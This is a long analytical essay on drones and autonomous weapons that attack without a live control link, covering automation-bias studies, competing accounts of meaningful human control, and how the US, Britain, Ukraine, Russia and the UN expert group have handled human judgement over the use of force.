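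| | General public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

These rates understate how persuasive the wrong advice was, because with only two possible answers it contradicted only the people who were initially right. If both groups were as accurate in these rounds as during practice, the AI's advice led the public to abandon about 35 per cent of their correct answers and the cadets about 11 per cent.

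Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training may explain the difference, but the study cannot prove this because the cadets were volunteers, knew more about AI than the public and took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, which is sensible as long as the description is true.

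*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports less encouraging results from a simulation closer to a drone pilot's decision. Participants had to distinguish enemy fighters from civilians in ambiguous images and decide whether to kill them. A robot then disagreed at random, and participants reversed their judgements in response, although random disagreement contains no information about who is in the picture.

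People may defer to a machine without noticing. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on military moral dilemmas, no participant who received a robot's advice mentioned following it blindly, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." These are self-reports, so they don't show whether participants really were more independent on moral questions or only believed they were.

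### What a hurried approval adds

In the earlier example of a busy civilian road, which used invented numbers, software marked 40 military and 25 civilian vehicles as targets. Suppose that a person must now approve each attack and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the military targets. Suppose also that a hurried person stops 20 per cent of the attacks on civilian vehicles, while a careful one stops 80 per cent.

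| Approval | Military vehicles attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 25 | 38% |
| Hurried | 38 | 20 | 34% |
| Careful | 38 | 5 | 12% |

Someone who wants to remove the human can point to the first two rows, where approval makes little difference. In the cost example, the wrongful harm that autonomy adds (*h*) is small when the alternative is a person who approves nearly everything. The last row instead supports giving the approver more time or fewer targets. An army that has let approval become hurried will see little downside to autonomy, partly because it has already lost most of what the human contributed.

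Whether people decide before or after they see advice probably matters too. In both aircraft experiments, participants committed to an answer before they saw any advice. A person who approves targets that software has already marked may never form an independent opinion, so automation bias could be worse than in the experiments. Terminal guidance avoids this problem because the pilot chooses the target before the software takes over.

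Supervising several drones makes it harder to approve targets carefully. If five drones find targets in the same minute, their operator has an average of 12 seconds for each. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* warns that a fighter pilot supervising drones could overlook a civilian aircraft that software wrongly listed as a threat. The paper argues that this could happen but does not report observing it in pilots.

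Andersson and Othman (2026), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, tested a simpler arrangement in which 33 participants watched simulated supply runs by a ground robot while a drone scouted ahead. On some runs the system asked participants whether to take control, and on others it drove without their input. They felt more responsible when asked, and reported no significant increase in mental workload. When the drone's pictures contradicted the robot's sensors, they intervened more often but did not take significantly longer to decide.

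This suggests that prompting operators at particular moments can keep them involved without exhausting them. But the test used only one ground robot, which carried supplies, and involved no shooting, so it is weak evidence about how a person would choose targets for five armed drones.

### Why a crew under fire may behave differently

None of these experiments varied the danger to the person making the decision or isolated the effect of time pressure. In the harder rounds of the aircraft task, participants had less time and more of the aircraft was hidden. They changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in those rounds, but either difficulty could have caused the increase.

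People may seem more careful in the laboratory than they would be in the field. The AI in the aircraft task was wrong about half the time, while software an army adopts should be right far more often. According to a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. After a hundred correct targets, a tired pilot has little reason to examine the next one closely. On the other hand, an experienced crew knows the ground and can often see what its last strike hit, while the participants could not see the results of theirs.

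Accidents offer some evidence of how people decide when they believe they are in danger. In 2003 the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note that established practice favoured the automatic settings. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew believed it was under attack, shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. These cases suggest that people who feel threatened can trust a machine too little as well as too much. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), who study air-defence incidents in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, argue that training, design and procedures can reduce automation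 bias.

Laboratory experiments better represent the conditions of a drone pilot in an apartment in Lviv than those of one in a trench. Like the participants, the remote pilot sits in front of a screen and is in little immediate danger. Moving pilots away from the front could therefore improve their decisions as well as protect them, as long as the army does not use their safety as a reason to give each of them more drones.

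## Whether human control can be meaningful without a live link

Once a drone without a link has taken off, nobody can watch its attack or cancel it, so any human control over it must come from choices made before launch. Diplomats and lawyers usually discuss whether that is enough as a question of "meaningful human control". States have agreed that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force, but according to Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, the international consensus goes no further.

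To compare these accounts, suppose that a crew launches a drone that sends and receives no signals. Its software recognises one type of target, self-propelled howitzers (artillery guns on tracks). It may attack only inside a marked square two kilometres wide, and only in the half hour after launch. If it finds no howitzer in that time, it disarms itself and crashes. The crew and its commander chose the square, the target type and the time limit, but they don't know which howitzer the drone will hit, when, or who will be nearby.

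### What the main accounts require

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a British campaign group that took its name from a treaty article on reviewing new weapons. In a paper for a United Nations meeting, Article 36 (2016) starts from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts him, without understanding why, has no real control either. The group derives four requirements:

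- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the place.
- A person judges and acts in time, with some potential to intervene.
- Somebody is accountable.

The group wants this control over each attack because the law of armed conflict requires people to judge attacks one at a time. An attack can include several explosions and targets, but it needs some boundary. If an army could call a week of fighting across a province one "attack", a single legal judgement would cover many killings that nobody had considered separately.

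The howitzer drone does fairly well by this standard. Roff and Moyes (2021), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing first written in 2016, would forbid a weapon from going on to a second attack without a new order. The drone cannot do this because it explodes on its first target. Its small area and short flight also help. According to Article 36, a larger area or a longer time means less control in any given environment, because people come and go and the commander's intentions may change.

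Intervention is difficult without a live link. The group thinks that a weapon operating "over a longer period of time" may need some means of stopping it, so a half-hour flight might not. Roff and Moyes accept intervention by "another system, process, or human", so the timer that disarms the drone might count. But the main reason for wanting to intervene is to respond to things like a school bus, which a timer cannot do.

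Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, propose a less demanding standard. People must make informed, conscious decisions to use the weapon and know enough about the target, weapon and surroundings to judge that the attack is lawful. The weapon's designers must have tested it, and its operators must be properly trained. The standard does not require anyone to be able to abort the attack. They point out that people have used projectiles they could not call back since the first thrown rock, and that a standard armies have almost never met cannot explain what is new about autonomy. The howitzer drone probably meets their standard if the crew has good, recent information about the square.

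The comparison with a rock has a weakness, though, because someone who throws a rock has usually seen the target and the rock lands within seconds, whereas the crew has not seen the howitzer and half an hour may pass before the attack. A landmine is a closer precedent, since it too waits for a target that nobody has chosen individually. Most states have renounced mines that target people.

*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) compares four definitions of meaningful human control and finds that only Horowitz and Scharre's omits the ability to intervene. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks they are right to omit it. He considers control meaningful if a human "maintains the ability to understand and shape" what the system does. People can do this as designers and testers, as operators or as supervisors, and less involvement in one role calls for more in another. The howitzer drone has no supervisor,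 so it would need more testing and stricter planning. But testing can only partly replace supervision, because it can establish how reliably the software recognises howitzers but not whether a family is sheltering behind a particular one.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for such control, which they adapt from a theory of when people are responsible for their ordinary actions. One condition, "tracking," requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. One test is whether the system would behave differently if there were children at the target. A system can have a good record and still fail this condition. They describe image software that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background,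 so a husky in the snow would have fooled it.

"Tracing" requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand what it does and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

By itself, the howitzer drone fails the tracking condition, because it would attack a howitzer with children beside it as readily as one without. People can compensate by arranging the surroundings, as road planners might give self-driving cars lanes without pedestrians. An army could choose to use the drone over an empty marsh, but it can't stop people from walking in. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't require the human to be close to the attack in time or space, but they conclude that a system which can start attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment is not under meaningful human control.

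A more practical approach is to limit how armies use such weapons. SIPRI's *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Stockholm peace research institute wrote with the International Committee of the Red Cross in 2020, proposes controls on the weapon, on its surroundings and on how people work with it. ICRC (2022) gives examples, and the howitzer drone meets some of them:

| Proposed limit | The howitzer drone |
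|---|---|
| Targets that are military by nature | Meets it |
| Limited duration, area and scale | Meets it, if the army launches few of them |
| No civilians or civilian objects present | Depends on the square |
| Human supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation | Fails, apart from the timer |

The Red Cross calls for a combination of such limits, so failing one of them may not rule a weapon out. It would ban all autonomous weapons that target people.

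Most of these accounts could allow the howitzer drone over a marsh that someone has just checked, but none could easily allow it over a village. Losing the link matters little if nothing likely to happen after launch would change a reasonable commander's mind. For the same reason, a drone that kept learning in flight would be poorly suited to operating without a link. Lundgren and Wood argue that nobody could adequately test a system that might alter its own program, so its commander could not know what he was launching.

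### The argument from the crew's safety

The argument for cutting the link also has a moral version. In 2010 the philosopher Bradley Strawser argued that commanders must not order soldiers to take potentially lethal risks that the mission doesn't require. He was defending remotely piloted aircraft, but others can extend his principle to drones without a link:

1. A commander must not expose soldiers to lethal risk needlessly.
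2. A control link exposes the people who use it to lethal risk.
3. A drone without a link can do the same job.
4. Commanders should therefore do without the link wherever possible.

The first premise is hard to deny. The second is much less true of a pilot in another city, so in many cases the first two premises support moving the pilot farther away rather than doing without one.

The third premise is the weakest, because the job includes destroying the howitzer without killing the wrong people. Strawser's principle applies only when other things are equal, and he did not think commanders had to choose a safer weapon if it made their soldiers less able to fight justly. If the link lets a pilot see a child and call off the strike, the risk it brings is not needless. The conclusion follows only where the link does little to protect civilians.

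### When danger makes a precaution unfeasible

Under Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol, as SIPRI (2020) explains, those who plan or decide on an attack must also do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. When choosing weapons and methods, they must take all feasible precautions to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

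When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that "feasible" meant practicable or practically possible, taking account of all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A crew's survival is a military consideration. The dispute is over whether danger to the crew can excuse an army from taking a precaution and, if so, how much danger is required.

NATO's pilots faced this question over Kosovo in 1999, when they flew above 15,000 feet for part of the campaign to stay out of reach of Serbian air defences. A committee that advised the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal found nothing inherently unlawful in flying so high, but said commanders still had to take practicable measures to tell military targets from civilian ones.

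Asa Kasher, an Israeli philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, argued that a state owes more to its own soldiers than to foreign civilians in places it does not control. Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied in 2009 that soldiers must accept some risk to spare civilians on the other side. Their view fits Article 57 better, because a duty that disappeared whenever it endangered a soldier would hardly ever apply in a war. But neither the Protocol nor Margalit and Walzer specify how much risk a soldier must take.

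The answer also depends on which precaution the army wants to drop. In the earlier example of a ten-minute flight, a pilot who steered by radio throughout had a 45 per cent chance of being located, while asking for human approval of the attack added only 0.1 percentage points to the chance of being located. Suppose that one located crew in a hundred dies, and that human approval prevents one civilian death in every 5,000 flights. Over 100,000 flights, asking for approval would lead to the death of one crew and save 20 civilians, while steering by hand would lead to the deaths of about 450 crews. On these invented numbers, an army could reasonably call steering by hand unfeasible, but it would have difficulty saying the same of approval.

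Real commanders don't have such figures, and SIPRI stresses that weighing civilian harm against military advantage requires a value judgement that calculation cannot replace. Jamming may also make approval impossible. Even then, the army is excused only from that precaution, and the attack must still be lawful. If the commander can't learn enough to direct the attack at a military target, or expects excessive civilian harm, he has to wait or use something else.

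The commander had a duty to take care in choosing the weapon, and he chose one that would leave him unable to see the target area. That duty remains even if the duty to cancel seems to disappear with the link because the crew can no longer see a reason to cancel. SIPRI treats an attack as starting when someone activates the weapon, because everything in the area that fits its target profile is in danger from then on. Before the crew launches, the commander must therefore judge everything that could reasonably happen in the square during the next half hour. On a rival view, the attack starts only when the weapon detects or selects a target, and with the howitzer drone, no human would be judging anything at that moment.

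A drone that transmits nothing can still receive a recall order, which an army could broadcast from a powerful station far behind the front without revealing the crew's position. Someone would need information that justified the recall, perhaps from a reconnaissance aircraft or a resident's phone call, and jamming might block the order. Designers would also have to decide whether a jammed drone should continue its attack, which could mean missing a recall, or abort, which would let the enemy stop attacks by jamming. This is a small-scale version of the always/never dilemma of nuclear command. A receiver would still be a cheap precaution, and crew safety alone would not justify leaving it out.

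### Approving zones instead of attacks

In a Lieber Institute essay, Michael Carey argues that human approval of each attack can no longer be the main safeguard, and proposes that commanders approve places and times instead. Each weapon would have certified ratings for the kinds of attack it can carry out by itself. Commanders would divide the map into cells, classify the risk in each one, and set the maximum autonomy allowed there for a limited time.

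In a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, a drone with the right certification could attack a defined class of target by itself. In a cell with a hospital, only a more highly certified drone could choose targets, and the others would need direct human control. The drone would carry the map on board and change its behaviour when it crossed a boundary or the time limit expired.

Armies already use similar tools, such as no-fire areas and "kill boxes" that they open and close at set times. On warships with the Aegis defence system, commanders choose among prepared programs instead of approving every interception. Carey's scheme would also give the commander a decision he has time to make, and it would record who opened each cell, when, and for how long. The howitzer drone is close to what Carey has in mind, so its weak points are a fair test of the scheme.

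**Stale maps.** Carey argues that choosing a program for each drone is not enough, partly because a commander can't change the program in flight without a link. But he can't change the map in flight without a link either. Carey relies on time limits to deal with this. Suppose that civilians enter an empty cell at random, on average once every five hours. If *t* is the number of hours since somebody last checked the cell, then

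chance that a civilian has entered = 1 − *e*<sup>−*t*/5</sup>

| Time since the last check | Chance that a civilian has entered |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 10% |
| 2 hours | 33% |
| 6 hours | 70% |
| 12 hours | 91% |

A half-hour window therefore gives little protection if the commander based it on a six-hour-old photograph. The time limit would have to run from the last check rather than from when he opened the cell.

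A civilian walking at 5 kilometres an hour crosses the two-kilometre square in 24 minutes, and a car travelling at 60 crosses it in two. No practical time limit is short enough to exclude the car. Being in the square does not necessarily put a civilian in danger. If the explosion is lethal within 20 metres, a person at a random spot has only about a 0.03 per cent chance of being that close to a particular howitzer. But people don't stand at random spots. They use the same roads, barns and tree lines as soldiers, and rescuers go to places where something has just exploded. If the software can mistake the car for a howitzer, the civilian inside is also in danger, however far away the real howitzer is.

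A drone that can't use satellite positioning gradually loses track of where it is. Carey treats this error as measurable and would refuse to certify a drone for any cell too small for it. Suppose the cell is a square 2 kilometres wide and the error grows to 2 per cent of the distance flown. After 20 kilometres the drone may be 400 metres out, so it must stay that far inside every edge, which leaves a square 1.2 kilometres wide, or 36 per cent of the original area. After 50 kilometres the error is a full kilometre and no usable area is left. Terrain matching would correct much of the drift, unless fog or snow hid the landmarks. Time limits are easier to enforce, since even a cheap quartz clock rarely drifts by more than a few seconds a day.

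Carey counts a cell as low-risk if it contains no civilians and no friendly troops. But no map can show in advance which enemy soldiers will surrender and so become unlawful to attack. Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian drones whose pilots saw them through the camera. A silent drone that targets soldiers would have to recognise raised hands by itself, and one that targets howitzers may kill a crew surrendering next to its gun. Armies lawfully fire artillery shells, which can't accept a surrender either, but a gun crew can stop firing when an observer reports a white flag. A silent drone may still be searching for its target twenty minutes after the flag went up.

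These problems are smallest at sea, over open ground under constant watch, and for large military objects that look unlike anything civilian. The scheme suits those cases quite well, but not a drone that hunts infantry near a town where some residents have stayed.

### Whether a person must judge each attack

Some critics would reject the howitzer drone even over an empty marsh. Heller's *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* quotes Christof Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings. Heyns held that the decision to use force is so grave that a human should "decide afresh" each time, even if a machine would be more accurate. For the same reason, Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, wants an operator to decide on each attack close to the time it happens.

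Heller answers that autonomous weapons carry out rules people gave them and don't decide anything themselves, so when one kills, the humans who set its targets have decided to kill. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the machine has taken over a moral choice, but it doesn't fully answer Heyns, who wants someone to consider the particular case. A commander can decide on Monday that howitzers in a certain square are fair targets without considering the one parked beside a clinic on Tuesday.

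Heller's stronger argument is that critics compare the machine with a calm, rational soldier who sees clearly, while real soldiers are tired, frightened and biased. He expects autonomous weapons to eventually comply with the law better than people do, and would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". Nobody has yet shown such performance in combat, but if the machines become that good, insisting on a human decision would cause more civilian deaths, a consequence Heyns openly accepts.

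*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College study, goes further and argues that humans are "always in control" of autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. This makes the idea of control useless, since every weapon that people build and launch would count as controlled. Deveraux's practical proposals are more demanding. He wants trained and certified planners, a proper planning process before anyone releases the weapon, a checklist of restrictions for each mission, and investigations when something goes wrong.

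Carey's own objection to approving each attack is that it is often dishonest. He argues that an operator who approves machine-generated targets within seconds is not exercising judgement, and that the procedure often amounts to "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". The experiments on automation bias give this charge some support, and Article 36 would agree that such an approval is not real control. But the objection applies only to hurried approval, and an army can slow approval down.

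Control by zone can also lead officers to sign approvals without real review. A stretch of front 100 kilometres long and 20 deep contains 2,000 cells of one square kilometre. If officers reclassify every cell every two hours, they make 24,000 decisions a day. At one minute each, that is 400 hours of work, or fifty people on eight-hour shifts. If a hundred drone crews each launched ten drones a day, approving every launch individually would take only 1,000 decisions a day.

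The staff could open only the cells it needed, or draw larger ones, but a larger cell makes each judgement less specific, which is the dilution Article 36 warned about. Carey also expects AI to become better than people at classifying cells and would welcome AI-drafted maps, as long as humans make the final designation. But an officer who quickly signs off a hundred machine-drafted cells is in much the same position as the operator Carey criticises.

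Zones would still be useful as an additional limit on drones whose targets a person also approves, because they would catch some of that person's mistakes. But Carey proposes them as a replacement for approval, so they would have to work without a person to catch the mistakes they allow.

### Who answers when nobody could intervene

Suppose the howitzer drone kills a farmer on his tractor. DiNapoli discusses a similar case, in which a commander sends a drone to attack a man in a blue hat within a small square on the map, and it kills a civilian. If several men there wore blue hats, or the real target was not wearing one, responsibility lies mainly with the commander and the intelligence staff who described the target. If the drone mistook a yellow hat for a blue one, responsibility may lie with the people who designed and tested it. In the tractor case, investigators would ask whether the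 commander should have known that people were farming in the square, and whether the testers should have discovered that the software confused tractors with howitzers.

Programmers and commanders may both have a partial excuse. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how a responsibility gap can open even though everyone means well. The programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that commanders will allow for them, while the commanders accept responsibility for the attack but overestimate the software. As a result, no one who understands the weakness expects to answer for it. Carey's certificates would close this gap only if they listed objects the weapon is known to misidentify, such as tractors, and the commander had to confirm that he had considered them before he opened the cell.

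Criminal law may not reach either group. Roff and Moyes report an argument that a commander would at most have been reckless, and that international law has no framework for prosecuting recklessness in combat. They suggest treating the weapon as a tool and, where existing rules fall short, refining the commander's duties through ideas such as strict liability or dereliction of duty. Heller thinks such gaps are greatly overstated and sees no significant difference here between human soldiers and autonomous weapons. He has a point, because a pilot who makes an honest mistake usually goes unpunished too, and someone can still be responsible for a death when nobody is criminally liable.

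Investigators can ask a pilot what he saw and can often watch his video. The howitzer drone sends no video and probably destroys its memory when it explodes. The army still has the map, the software version and the launch time, but not the image the software took for a howitzer. After the strike in Zaporizhzhia, investigators had to work partly from the wreckage of similar drones.

Deveraux suggests a formal database of accidents like the one the American military keeps for aviation safety. But people can't report an accident they don't know about, and the crew of a silent drone may never learn whether it hit a howitzer, a tractor or an empty field. A reconnaissance drone filming the square would give them a record. It could also show the howitzer and its surroundings before the attack to a person, who could still call off the attack if the attack drone carried a receiver.

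## What states have promised and what they have done

When a rule on human control comes under pressure, a government can abandon it, reword it to fit what its army already does, or keep it only for some targets and places. Open abandonment is the easiest to recognise. Several European countries recently left the treaty banning landmines because of the threat from Russia, as ThePrint notes, and they had to say so publicly. A reworded rule seems intact until somebody compares it with the earlier version, as happened with the submarine rules when the meaning of "merchant vessel" narrowed. When a government keeps a rule only for some targets and places, official papers rarely show it, so one has to look at which weapons its army fields and where it uses them.

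### The American directive

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in 2023. Both editions require weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks, the United States called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level varies with the weapon and the circumstances. A commander who understands a drone and decides where to release it may be exercising enough judgement even if nobody approves the target it finds. The United States can therefore field autonomous weapons without breaking or rewording the rule.

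Under the 2012 edition, if communications failed or degraded, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform was not to select and attack any target that an authorised operator had not already chosen. A drone with terminal guidance was allowed to finish its dive into the tank its pilot had marked, but not to look for another target if the tank got away.

But that clause never covered weapons classed as autonomous, which are designed to choose targets. The Pentagon could keep the clause unchanged and still buy a drone with no link to an operator, as long as the drone went through a different procedure. Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent. An army that was losing drone crews every day would have little trouble showing that its need was urgent.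 Attacks on operators could therefore speed up American adoption of autonomous weapons without any change to the sentence about human judgement.

Another requirement does more to restrain a drone that has no link to its operator. If a weapon can't complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must end the attack or get further instructions from an operator. A drone without a link can't get instructions, so it must end the attack. The requirement limits how long and how far the software may search, but it doesn't restrict which targets the software may search for.

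American practice in the war with Iran suggests that having a person in the process can make little difference. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes American and Israeli forces using AI to identify and select targets in that war. An algorithm reportedly picked out a school that the United States then struck, allegedly because of outdated data, and human oversight failed to catch the error. A United Nations fact-finding mission has reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a potential war crime. Nobody has blamed the strike on a lost link or a frightened drone crew. If the account is right, people had a chance to exercise judgement and still let the target through, as one would expect from the experiments on hurried approval.

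### Britain's optional human

One British minister wanted a human in the loop and also the power to remove that human "when required". A weapon that allows this must already be able to find and attack targets by itself, so the promise of human control depends on whoever decides when to remove the human. "When required" is also a poor limit unless somebody specifies the conditions, which might include heavy jamming or the loss of several crews in a week.

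In November 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom in London, obtained British documents that describe targeting as "autonomous by default, human by exception". Officers use "targeting" to cover many tasks, including finding objects, identifying them and matching weapons to them, so the phrase alone does not establish that software would decide to fire. Under that default, however, someone would have to justify involving a person, whereas the usual practice is to require a justification for removing one.

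The number of mistakes a person can stop then depends on how cases come to count as exceptions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software marks 1,000 targets, 50 of them by mistake, and refers the 100 with the lowest confidence scores to a person. These 100 include 20 of the mistakes. A careful person who catches 80 per cent of the mistakes they see stops 16, and 34 go through. The person never sees 30 of those 34 because the software gave them higher confidence scores, as it might if it misidentified a tractor as a gun. If the same person had time to check all 1,000 targets equally carefully, only 10 mistakes would go through.

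On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His statement warned of a point at which AI improves itself without human direction. That is a different danger from a drone that picks its own target, and a government could sincerely oppose self-improving AI while buying such drones. But campaigners will presumably quote the word "always" back at him, because his country's documents treat human involvement as an exception.

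Britain's purchases and partnerships do not show how autonomous its weapons will become. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026), from a group that campaigns against armed drones, lists £5 billion for military drones, over £5 billion for military AI and £1.8 billion for a Digital Targeting Web, out of £298 billion of military spending over four years. Such a budget counts remotely piloted and autonomous drones together, so the totals give little indication of whether people or machines will choose the targets.

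Burnham signed an agreement with Ukraine on 24 August. According to Cole and Wilkinson, it makes Britain the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military systems on battlefield data. Such data could improve either software that advises a person or software that acts alone. A month later Burnham announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces deploy AI, and they worry about Britain's reliance on American technology.

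Ministers' everyday language is vaguer than Burnham's appeal. UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026) records a written answer of 20 October on Britain's work with other countries to regulate military AI. In it, the Foreign Office minister Uma Kumaran promised "safe, legal and ethical" development and use but did not mention human control. Nobody had asked her about it specifically, so the omission proves little by itself, but it fits with what British diplomats had argued in Geneva a few weeks before.

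### Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine has few written rules to abandon if it adopts fully autonomous weapons. In March 2025 it had no legal definition of autonomy, and Fedorov spoke openly of full autonomy as the eventual aim. Ukraine is also the clearest case of a government citing the danger to operators as a reason for autonomy.

Ukraine has been more cautious in practice than in its ambitions. People still choose nearly all the ground targets. The exceptions are the tests over occupied Crimea and, if the drone maker's account is true, the one at Chasiv Yar. People do not choose every target of the Octopus interceptor, so the norm that a person chooses the target seems to hold for some targets and not for others.

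The caution may have a practical explanation, however. Recognition software still misses targets that pilots see, so an army has reason to keep the pilots even without a norm. If Ukrainian units still ask a person before attacking people on the ground once the software improves, the norm is probably part of the reason.

Russia's actions differ more from its words. In September 2026 its delegate in Geneva welcomed a draft on autonomous weapons as "another step in the right direction", according to a United Nations transcript. Two months earlier, according to Ukrainian evidence, a Russian drone had picked its own final target at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Russia has not publicly acknowledged that strike, so there is no official justification to examine. It may be keeping quiet because it is not proud of removing the human from the decision, or simply because it does not want to discuss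 dead civilians.

Russia opposes a binding treaty but loses little by welcoming a draft that doesn't bind it. Both armies fielded the weapons before governments agreed on rules for them, so neither government has had to renounce a rule to do so.

### From "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment"

The United Nations talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The Japan Times (2021) reported that the treaty's previous review conference ended in December 2021 without progress after Japan, the United States and others blocked moves toward binding rules.

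The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) then spent three years on the elements of a possible agreement. Its *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It prohibited weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also listed measures that states "should" take, such as limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.

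By September 2026 the chair had reordered the key phrase to read "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of one afternoon's debate, records why several delegations cared a great deal about the order. Israel had objected that the old phrase could be read as requiring people to keep controlling a weapon while it operates. In Israel's view, humans can exercise their judgment through design, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon.

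Britain supported the change too. Its delegate said that human mechanisms of control were "only one facet" of the controls that might be needed, and that the critical thing was to keep human judgement in applying the law. On that reading, limits built into the weapon could count as control. Greece accepted the new phrase on nearly the opposite reading, that humans still exercise the control. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted the word "human" attached to both nouns, which would have settled whether the control had to be human.

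This is the clearest example of rewording in the official record. Neither phrase requires a live link, but the old one left more room to argue for one. Under the new phrase, a state can say that a map boundary and a timer count as control and that the commander exercised judgement before launch. The change is not necessarily a retreat from the law. The Red Cross told the same meeting that the law of war doesn't always demand direct control over the weapon itself, only over its effects in a specific attack. That standard is still demanding, and a drone out of contact over a village would probably fail it.

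In September the chair also deleted a paragraph of the December text that prohibited states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that could not comply with the law. He explained that some delegations found "shall" too much like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. His proposals had also removed the reference to the number of attacks a weapon may make and a restriction to targets that are military by nature, and the Red Cross asked for both to be restored.

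Bangladesh worried that phrases such as "can limit" would make safeguards optional. The Red Cross read "can" as requiring that the user be able to impose the limit, and insisted that all the measures were a minimum. Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations. All three were discussing the same few lines, and a text that allows such different readings will mostly restrain states that already want to be restrained.

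By contrast, it became harder to argue that a weapon falls outside the definition. On the last day, according to another United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the definition covers whatever a system "is capable of" doing, regardless of its purpose or main function. The group had considered definitions based on purpose but did not adopt them. A weapon is autonomous if people name only a class of object and leave software to find examples, whereas people who pick out a particular enemy formation have chosen the targets themselves.

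| Weapon | What people choose | Autonomous under the September definition? |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone with terminal guidance only | The particular target | No |
| Shahed flying to fixed coordinates | The point of impact | No, since software selects nothing |
| The Zaporizhzhia drone, on the Ukrainian account | A petrol station and a type of object | Yes |
| The silent howitzer drone | A square on the map and a type of target | Yes |
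| A drone whose human approver can be switched off | The target, as long as the human is switched on | Yes, because it can attack without one |

Under the wording in the last row, a British weapon built so that ministers can remove the human when required would count as autonomous from the start, even when a person approved every shot. The wording would also make it harder for Britain to avoid the label as it once did, by defining autonomy as something no machine could do. But the definition only determines which weapons the rules cover, so a weapon can count as autonomous without being forbidden.

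The experts formally adopted their report by consensus on 4 September, a few hours after Turkey put its reservations on the record. Turkey said it would join the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new obligations, that "control and human judgment" did not mean constant direct control, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. It also understood the text to allow autonomous functions that a human had authorised beforehand, including for a weapon's "self-protection". That reading might cover a drone that attacks whatever threatens it.

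### Lost links and endangered operators

The December draft has no clause on lost links or on danger to the people who operate weapons. The closest measure is for states to ensure that a weapon can be deactivated in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself, so a self-destruct timer is enough. The silent howitzer drone would satisfy this measure and those on a defined perimeter and military objects. A silent drone that hunted infantry would have more difficulty satisfying the measure on military objects, because soldiers are not objects.

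In September one proposed edit came much closer to a rule on links. It would have required humans to keep the capacity to "give effect to that judgment throughout the operation of the system". A drone that received nothing would have failed this requirement, though one that could receive a recall order might have met it. Singapore objected that the edit implied constant human control and so contradicted the idea of autonomy, citing air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds and nobody has time to intervene.

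The example is good, but it supports only an exception for air defence, like the one in the American directive. Singapore's argument doesn't apply to a drone that spends half an hour looking for a gun, because there is plenty of time to recall it. The delegates could have written one rule for interceptors and a stricter one for weapons that search the ground, which would have preserved human control where it is most practical. Neither Singapore's argument nor Israel's depends on anyone targeting operators.

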